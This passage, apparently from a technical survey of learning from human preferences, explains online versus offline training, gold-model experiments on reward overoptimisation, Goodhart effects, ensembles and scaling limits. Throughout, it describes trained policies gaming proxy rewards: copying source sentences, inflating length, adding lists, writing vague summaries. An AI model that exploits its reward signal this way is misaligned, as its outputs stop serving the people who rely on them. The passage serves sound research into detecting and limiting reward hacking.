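In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. People picked the best of four texts. In one version, they judged only texts from the original model. In the other, they kept judging texts from the current policy while the experimenters retrained the reward model 19 times.

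For continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, 5,000 labels worked about equally well whether they were gathered once or throughout training. For summaries, with 60,000 labels, people preferred the policy whose labels were gathered throughout training on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The exact margins are unreliable, because in the same set of comparisons a policy trained on 30,000 labels beat one trained on 60,000 on 60% of the Reddit posts, which is hard to explain except by chance differences between runs.

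The policy with continuing labels also learned to copy whole sentences from the source. These made up 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries. The judges preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some judges checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They had found quality control harder when labels arrived continuously, and failed to notice the habit in time to penalise it. Continuing labels kept the reward model's record of the judges' opinions up to date, but those opinions didn't match the experimenters' notion of quality. For later work, they planned to collect labels in batches.

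### New answers, old labels

Many later experiments compare "online" with "offline" training, but these terms can mislead. In much of this work, "online" means that the current policy keeps producing new answers, while the judge's labels, or a reward model fitted to them, stay fixed. The offline method is usually *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which replaces the score r in the Bradley–Terry loss with β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Fitting the stored comparisons then adjusts the policy directly, without a separate reward model.

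In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training using the same stored comparisons and the same loss, a relative of DPO's. The online method used the comparisons to train a preference model, which then judged the policy's new answers. On four public datasets, the online method generally did better at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, and its best result was higher. This advantage is surprising because every online judgement derives from labels the offline method already has. Both methods eventually got worse with further training.

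Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain it by *coverage*, or how well the reference policy's answers represent those of the policies that training might produce. They measure coverage by the largest value of π(y)/π₀(y). DPO is guaranteed a good result only if this ratio is bounded for every possible policy, whereas RLHF needs a bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

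Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B half the time each and never gives C, and the judge likes A and B equally. After training, the policy gives A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. DPO's loss depends on the difference between log(0.45/0.5) for A and log(0.45/0.5) for B, which is zero, as it was before training. The loss is therefore unchanged, even though a tenth of the answers are now of a kind nobody has judged. RLHF samples answers from the current policy, so it soon samples C, where the KL penalty is infinite because the reference policy never gives that answer.

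The result assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, and the guarantee can still be weak if the ratio is large. The penalty limits only how often the policy gives C, so the reward model may still score C wrongly. But fresh answers can evidently help even if nobody labels them. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO and computed it on the current policy's unlabelled answers. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats.

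Tang and colleagues had tested whether more varied data explained the gap and didn't find this explanation convincing. The two results are compatible, since a worst-case theorem needn't describe the main cause in a typical run. Tang and colleagues also found that offline policies were better at identifying the preferred answer in a stored pair but wrote worse answers. Offline training did improve when the stored answers were generated by a policy close to the starting one.

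New answers do not have to come from the latest policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy that generated its training answers. A fixed reward model scored answers to general requests, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with a reference set, and accuracy on the Math500 problems.

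| Update of the copy that generates answers | AlpacaEval win rate | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Never | 53.2% | 53.7% |
| Every 100 steps | not tested | 58.9% |
| Every 10 steps | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| Every step | 83.1% | 58.7% |

Updating every ten steps worked nearly as well as updating every step. The gap between never updating and updating every step depends on the judge, and a different one, GPT-4o, put the AlpacaEval figures at 38.3% and 60.1% respectively. In the mathematics tests, a program compared each answer with a key, which left little room for prediction error. Those results suggest that old answers can hold training back even when their scores are correct.

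Training a policy on another model's answers helps less than training it on its own. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, a 9-billion-parameter model trained on preference pairs from a different model gained at most 1.7 points over its starting level, and often nothing. Trained on its own answers, it improved in 10 of 14 settings. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that the case against offline training rests largely on tests of DPO and similar methods, so a better offline method might narrow the gap, a possibility that none of these comparisons rules out.

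### New answers and new labels

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when the judge labels the new answers too. Each batch of labels brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next answers are more informative about what it has left to learn. If the judge labels only the starting policy's answers, reducing the error to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many labels in the worst case. If it labels new answers in every round, each further tenfold reduction takes about the same number of labels as the one before.

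The proof assumes a minimum batch size, a simple type of policy and a judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so it excludes judgement error. It also allows for planning, and Kim and colleagues show that two rounds are enough if the team carefully chooses which answers to compare before training starts.

Asghari and colleagues ran the closest modern counterpart to the 2017 test. They compared continuous updating of both models, described earlier, with gathering labels once and with a periodic version that collected 25,600 labels at a time and then retrained from the beginning. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the judge. Continuous and periodic updating both did much better than gathering labels once. The best version also chose which answers to compare, by drawing sixteen answers to each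 question and sending the judge the pair on which a hundred small reward predictors disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the result of 200,000 labels gathered at the start.

So disagreement was far more useful here than in the Atari experiments. The paper's larger claim, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. The simulated judge that supplied the labels also decided the final win rates, so the experiment measures how efficiently a policy learns to produce outputs the judge prefers. Gathering labels throughout training wasn't enough to keep it stable, either. Earlier online methods collapsed after a certain number of batches, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive amount to every training signal.

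Fresh labels also can't describe good behaviour that the policy never produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes this limit for language models, and Ibarz and colleagues had already found it in Atari games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore a lot before scoring, comparisons alone produced no progress, however many labels the system received. It began to learn only when the experimenters also gave it recordings of a person playing.

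## Measuring drift with a simulated judge: the 2022 overoptimisation experiments

Measuring how far a proxy reward has drifted from the target is expensive because it takes a lot of human labels from many points in training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human labellers. Researchers still use their method to study *overoptimisation*, the stage at which raising the proxy reward further makes the answers worse.

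### The gold-model method

Gao and colleagues call the stand-in the "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and OpenAI had originally trained it on people's preferences to help develop InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT.

The researchers took pairs of answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They set aside 10,000 for testing and used the other 90,000 to train proxy reward models that were smaller than the gold model, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded its proxy and gold scores as it moved away from its starting point.

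The comparisons are stored judgements of the starting policy's answers. But unlike a human judge, the gold model can score any new answer almost for free, so the experimenters can measure the drift directly. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the starting average.

In most runs the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among 10 answers picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). When choosing among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

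### Two formulas for the gold score

The formulas use the distance d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. The square root is a natural choice if scores follow a normal distribution, because raising their average by m standard deviations then requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, and doubling the gain quadruples that minimum.

For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Rank the policy's possible answers by proxy score, and let u be the fraction that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Taking the best of n multiplies an answer's probability by n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers, and log u averages −1/n among them, so

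KL = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence rises from 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 to about 10 for n = 60,000. The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that the formula is in general an upper bound. For example, if a policy always gives the same answer, picking the best of a thousand copies changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

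Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it curves back down.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mislabels the distance α/(2β) as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is βd.

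If best-of-n has α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 147 answers. The score falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000. If reinforcement learning has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, and the whole gain has disappeared by 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. It then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The reinforcement learning formula is known to fail very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

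### Why KL doesn't compare methods

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did for the same effect, by about a factor of ten in KL according to Lambert's *Lecture 9*. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, so a policy at 40 nats isn't necessarily more overoptimised than one at 5 if different methods produced them. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

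Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, worked out the most reward any method could gain for a given divergence. In their tests on summaries and on safe answers to harmful requests, best-of-n came close to this limit, while reinforcement learning and DPO fell well short of it at every divergence tested. However, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 answers to each question to get close to the limit at the highest divergences.

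### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and overoptimised less. In the reinforcement learning runs, α could be held constant across proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A small drop in β moves the peak a long way because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.16 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.34.

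More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the average test loss to 0.686, and going through them four times reduced it only to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so repeating old comparisons did not make up for a lack of new ones. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* later supplied one.

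Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiments covered only these two sizes, so a trend could easily have gone unnoticed.

At a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other runs, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

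### Selecting on a noisy score

Part of the gap between proxy and gold would appear even if the proxy's errors were pure noise. Let X be an answer's gold score and Z an independent error, and let the proxy score be X + Z. If both follow normal distributions, the expected gold score of an answer with proxy score c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If signal and noise have equal variances and both average 0, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold score of only 1.5, because the two are interchangeable and each contributes half of the total on average. The same thing happens when a school picks the pupils with the best marks in one exam and they do less well in the next.

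David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who classified the ways Goodhart's law operates, call this *regressional* Goodhart. It makes the proxy score too optimistic, but it can't make the gold score fall, because a higher proxy score always implies a higher expected gold score. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of the signal, a proxy score of 3 implies an expected gold-score gain of 0.3. Gao and colleagues linked this effect to α, which is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, but they needed a different explanation for β.

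### Errors that favour bad answers

Their explanation is that optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the comparisons, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. If longer answers were always better among the stored pairs, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. The policy's answers will then grow past the point where extra length helps. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *extremal* Goodhart.

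A few such answers are enough to cause the decline. Suppose 89.9% of a policy's answers are ordinary and score 0 under both models, 10% are good and score 1 under both, and the remaining 0.1% are bad and score −1 under the gold model but 2 under the proxy. Because the bad answers have the highest proxy score, best-of-n selects one whenever its sample includes one.

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping a bad answer | Average proxy score | Average gold score |
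|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

Up to about 40 answers, drawing more mostly improves the chance of finding a good one. Beyond that, nearly every set already contains a good answer, and drawing more mainly raises the chance that a bad one is chosen instead. The error depends on quality and inflates the scores of exactly those answers that the gold model scores lowest, so it isn't noise in the earlier sense.

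Not every error in the proxy leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so best-of-n always picks the best of the n answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, however, that analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by an improvement, depending on the conditions.

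### Very large errors

Independent errors can also undo the benefit of optimisation if extremely large ones are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls an error *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average proxy score by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times, the gain is again about 10, but the divergence falls to 0.00015 nats. Nearly all the policy's answers are the same as before, so the real quality hardly changes. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the policy can greatly raise its proxy score with almost no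 divergence.

If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the same trick requires a large KL divergence. Giving answers with errors above 1,000 just 1% of the time takes about 10 nats, and making the errors rarer and larger doesn't reduce that.

Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for simple selection. If the proxy's error is independent of quality and has a heavy enough tail, keeping only answers above a rising proxy threshold eventually returns average quality to its starting level. The average doesn't fall below that level, though Gao's formulas allow it to.

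To see whether real reward models behave this way, they examined two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a language model looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, but a policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would have moved 13 nats from the original policy to gain only about 0.02 in reward.

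Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain Gao's results. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments depended on quality, as in the table above. They acknowledge that a better search might have found extreme scores, and that OpenAI's models might have differed from the open ones. They also examined only scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors were light-tailed.

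### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether this prevents overoptimisation. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They varied how far each policy could move from the reference policy and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those in the dataset.

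With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the policy was only loosely constrained, it often did best just a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest did so less, and hardly at all with IPO. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data show that win rates rise and then fall, but not which formula is right. The gap is also harder to interpret than in Gao's experiments because people labelled this dataset and GPT-4 judged the win rates, so some of the decline could reflect disagreement between the two judges.

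Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the weakness in DPO's loss described earlier, which lets a policy move towards answers nobody has judged. If the stored labels conflict, the loss can be just as low for a policy that gives only unjudged answers. They then trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods made both sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to others that were not in the data.

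Ordinary checks during training gave little help in deciding when best to stop. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between win rate and how accurately the policy ranked pairs of answers.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a team can train several and trust a high score only when the models agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with openly available models. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and they trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to approximate how often human labellers disagree.

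They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose the proxies give one answer the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2 against 1.5, because of a single outlier. The second answer ranks higher by lowest score, 1.5 against 1. It also ranks higher when half the variance is subtracted from the average, by a wider margin of 1.5 against 0.

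With up to 12,500 answers per question, the ensembles improved the final gold score of best-of-n by about 30% over a typical single proxy, and by about 75% with the noisy labels. The gold score did not decline in either case when the ensemble used the lowest score or a variance penalty, but it did decline with the plain average when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources the ensemble needed by giving one reward model three separate outputs, which also lessened the decline.

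Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, partly because they used human labels and more varied ensembles. At each model size, they trained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on stored comparisons. But when two reward models built from different language models were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, their top picks differed more than half the time. Accuracy on stored comparisons was therefore a poor guide to how the models would score the answers that optimisation favours.

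This variety improved best-of-n results for summaries. The average win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fitted from one original model, and 90% with an ensemble fitted from five different original models.

All the models in an ensemble shared some mistakes. In one dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained a list, but after training against an ensemble, about half the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length, as did their longest overlap with the source text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that models trained on the same comparisons can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, in which case their disagreement can't reveal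 the error.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved both halves of this result. As more independently trained reward models are averaged, the resulting policy approaches the one that their long-run average would produce, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models' errors cancel out, this limiting policy is the best one under the gold reward. If the models share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it from the policy. A weak KL penalty makes a shared bias more harmful, as in the earlier example of overrated answers that quote a statistic.

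### Recent tests and softer selection

Later experiments found the same pattern with other kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on scores from written marking criteria and tested them on different questions. In medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had reached 72%, and the gap between them had widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In science, the gold score fell more steeply, by 22 points from its peak.

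Some remedies change how a system uses the score instead of improving the score. *Soft best-of-n* draws an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring one. This makes a single overrated answer less likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on robot controllers that act on images and instructions, with 75 candidates for each choice. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better soft settings added about 8 or 9 percentage points, while a very soft setting lost most of that gain because it made too little use of the scores. No single setting was best for every measure and every type of error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

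Another approach is to give unfamiliar answers lower scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score before picking the best answer. A further option is to give more weight to stored labels for answers that resemble the policy's current ones, though this can't help where no labelled answer is similar.

### What the gold model leaves out

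In these experiments the gold model is both the judge and the target, so the whole measured gap is prediction error. Gao and colleagues call the absence of judgement error the main limitation of their work.

When the proxy chose among 30,000 answers to the riddle, it picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored this answer at 0.55, above the 0.48 it had given to "A sponge". The recorded curve therefore shows an improvement where a person would say the gold model had made a mistake.

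The method can also underestimate the prediction error a team would face with human judges. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so the proxies may have predicted its scores more easily than they would a person's. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of a similar problem. They evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, and again with a separate language model that was not trained on those data. The second evaluation showed more overoptimisation.

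On tasks with an answer key, researchers can measure the decline without a gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to school mathematics problems, using several reward models to choose the solutions. The share of correct answers rose with n at first and then fell. Overoptimisation can therefore reduce real accuracy as well as a simulated judge's score. A reward model may choose a wrong solution because it mispredicted its judge or because the judge would have accepted the solution too, and this test counts both kinds of error without separating them.

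## How much optimisation a fixed set of comparisons can support

A team that collects its labels once must decide how hard to optimise against them. Gao and colleagues lacked a formula for the effect of data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The best achievable gain grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

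### The model

Suppose there is a long list of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Earlier, σ stood for the logistic function.) An answer is *admissible* for a question if it is a candidate reply to it. Each answer is admissible with probability p, independently of the others.

Before any question arrives, the team picks M pairs of answers and a judge compares them. The choice of pairs can't depend on the gold rewards or on the question. In the simplest version, the judge always prefers the answer with the higher gold reward. A new policy then uses the labels to choose an admissible answer to the question. The reference policy doesn't use the labels, so its average gold reward is μ. The gain is the new policy's average gold reward minus μ, and K is the largest average KL divergence from the reference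 policy that the team allows.

Aouad and colleagues prove that every policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit is the smaller of K, which restricts how far the policy can move, and log(1 + 2pM), which restricts how much the labels can improve its choices.

### Limited movement buys limited selection

The reference policy does not depend on the gold rewards, so the rewards of its answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising the average of a normal distribution by m standard deviations takes a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, as in the earlier account of Gao's formulas. A divergence of K nats can therefore raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), which is 2σ for two nats and 4σ for eight.

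Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, had already proved a limit of this kind for any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the best policy reaches the limit exactly when the rewards are normally distributed.

The argument comes from statistics. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, consider a scientist who tests 2,000 genes for a link with weight loss and reports the strongest. If no gene has any effect and each estimate has a standard error of σ, the strongest estimate will still exceed zero by up to σ√(2 log 2,000) = 3.9σ on average. Picking a gene at random from the top 20 lowers this limit to 3.0σ, because the choice then depends less on the noise.

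The scientist's gain is an illusion, unlike the gain in the theorem, which is real quality. The same calculation still limits reward drift. If the proxy's errors on the reference policy's answers average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, moving the policy K nats from the reference policy can raise the average error to at most s√(2K).

### Answers never compared are worth only the average

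The other half of the proof counts the answers that could produce a gain. M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. Because the gold rewards are independent, the labels give no information about an answer outside those pairs. Its expected reward is still μ, so choosing it gains nothing on average. Any gain must come from the compared answers, and on average at most 2pM of them are admissible for a given question.

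Suppose the policy had access to the exact gold reward of every compared answer, which is more information than comparisons can provide. The best it could do is choose the admissible answer with the highest reward. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and N here is about 2pM. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer that was not compared.

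This argument doesn't involve a reward model, so under its assumptions a better method of fitting one can't raise the ceiling. Noisy labels don't raise it either.

### A hundred times the labels for 45% more

Suppose that p is 0.01 and that K is large enough not to matter. The ceiling then depends only on M.

| Comparisons M | Admissible compared answers, at most, on average | Ceiling on the gain | Divergence needed to allow it |
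|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60 | 2.87σ | 4.1 nats |
| 30,000 | 600 | 3.58σ | 6.4 nats |
| 300,000 | 6,000 | 4.17σ | 8.7 nats |

Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labelling cost by 100 and raises the ceiling by about 45%, or 1.30σ. Raising it by another 1.30σ would take roughly 160 million comparisons.

The last column helps in deciding how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), so a hundredfold increase in labels justifies raising K by about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, that means choosing among about 16,000 answers instead of 165. A team that collects 300,000 comparisons but stops at 4.1 nats still has a ceiling of 2.87σ.

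The paper shows that a policy can get near this ceiling. Comparing every pair in a fixed group of about √(2M) answers once ranks the whole group, and the policy then chooses the highest-ranked admissible answer. As M and K grow, the gain from this method comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling.

At ordinary dataset sizes the gap is much wider. With 300,000 comparisons the group has 774 answers, and a question admits about eight of them. The best of eight is worth about 1.4σ, a third of the 4.17σ ceiling. With 3,000 comparisons the group has 77 answers, and a typical question admits one or none. The paper's guarantee for this method requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, so when p is 0.01 it needs at least 80,000 comparisons.

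The same method works when the judge's choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. The policy ranks answers by the share of comparisons each one won, and the noise averages out as the group grows.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula with the gold-model method, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 questions from a public dataset of chatbot requests and sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter language model. They split each set of answers into 300 pairs, which the gold model labelled. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

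The tests used 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For every proxy, the experimenters recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They needed the gold model to locate this peak, so the results show what a team could achieve if it knew exactly when to stop.

A second version replaced best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce. A third used labels drawn at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them.

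They fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten proxies in each setting and compared four choices of f. The table gives R², the share of the variation each curve accounts for, in four of the ten settings.

| Proxy size | Labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
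| 1.7 billion | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gain clearly grows far more slowly than M or √M, but the evidence that it grows as √log M rather than log M is much weaker. The two fit almost equally well for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. With exact labels, √log M fits slightly better for the two larger proxies, and the difference is statistically significant.

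This is unsurprising, because log M and √log M have almost the same shape over this range. Curves of the two forms that meet at 600 and 300,000 comparisons differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. Even at 300 million comparisons, the rise would be 2.1 times that seen in the experiment under log M and 1.8 times under √log M. The fits also leave a and b free, so they test the shape of the theoretical curve but not its height.

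### Why a calibrated proxy can't be overoptimised on average

The theorem limits how high the gold reward can go but gives no reason to expect it to fall. One step of the proof shows that, with the right proxy, the gold reward can't fall on average.

That proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the labels. Suppose answers A and B each appear in only one comparison, against each other, and A wins. The better of two random draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.56σ above the mean, so the proxy gives A a score of μ + 0.56σ and B a score of μ − 0.56σ. An answer that nobody compared gets μ.

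The policy knows only the labels and the question. Whichever answer it picks on that basis, the answer's expected gold reward is by definition its proxy score. Averaging over questions and sets of labels gives

average gold reward of the chosen answers = average proxy score of the chosen answers.

This holds for every policy in the model, including one that always takes the highest-scoring answer. A larger K can't lower the best achievable proxy score, so it can't lower the average gold reward. A proxy with this property is *calibrated*, and its average prediction error is zero for every policy. In the model, exceeding the recommended K would therefore waste effort but do no harm. When the gold score falls in an experiment, the proxy must be miscalibrated for the answers that optimisation favours.

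Calibration is a stronger requirement than errors averaging zero. Even if every score is unbiased, picking the highest one favours overrated answers, as in the earlier example of a noisy proxy. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge, which lowers high estimates, especially the less reliable ones.

The difference in reliability can change which answer ranks first. Suppose gold rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a raw proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent normal noise. The noise variance is 0.25 for the 99% of answers that are familiar in kind and 4 for the 1% that are unfamiliar. The expected gold reward is then 0.8 times the raw score for a familiar answer and 0.2 times for an unfamiliar one.

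| Raw proxy score | Share of such answers that are unfamiliar | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 38% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 90% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 99.6% | 1.2 |

The raw score is unbiased for every answer, yet the expected gold reward drops by almost half as the raw score rises from 4 to 6. A calibrated proxy avoids this drop by multiplying the raw scores of familiar answers by 0.8 and those of unfamiliar answers by 0.2. It therefore ranks a familiar answer with a raw score of 2 (1.6 after scaling) above an unfamiliar one with a raw score of 6 (1.2 after scaling).

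Multiplying every score by the same number would not help, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies this way after training, and the gold score still declined.

Miscalibration does more damage as optimisation gets stronger. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare the best policy for the proxy with the best policy for the gold reward, under the same KL penalty coefficient β. Switching from the gold reward to the proxy multiplies each answer's probability by e^(error/β), before rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. If the proxy overrates an answer by 2, the factor is about 7 when β is 1 and about 3,000 when the penalty is weakened to 0.25.

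A calibrated proxy is hard to build. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) argues that computing an expected reward from data requires a correct description of how rewards vary. Aouad's model assumes such a description, but no real team has one. Experience can correct frequent errors but does little to correct errors in rare, extreme cases, which are the cases strong optimisation selects. Calibrating a proxy to a judge also does not correct the judge's own errors.

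### Where the model departs from practice

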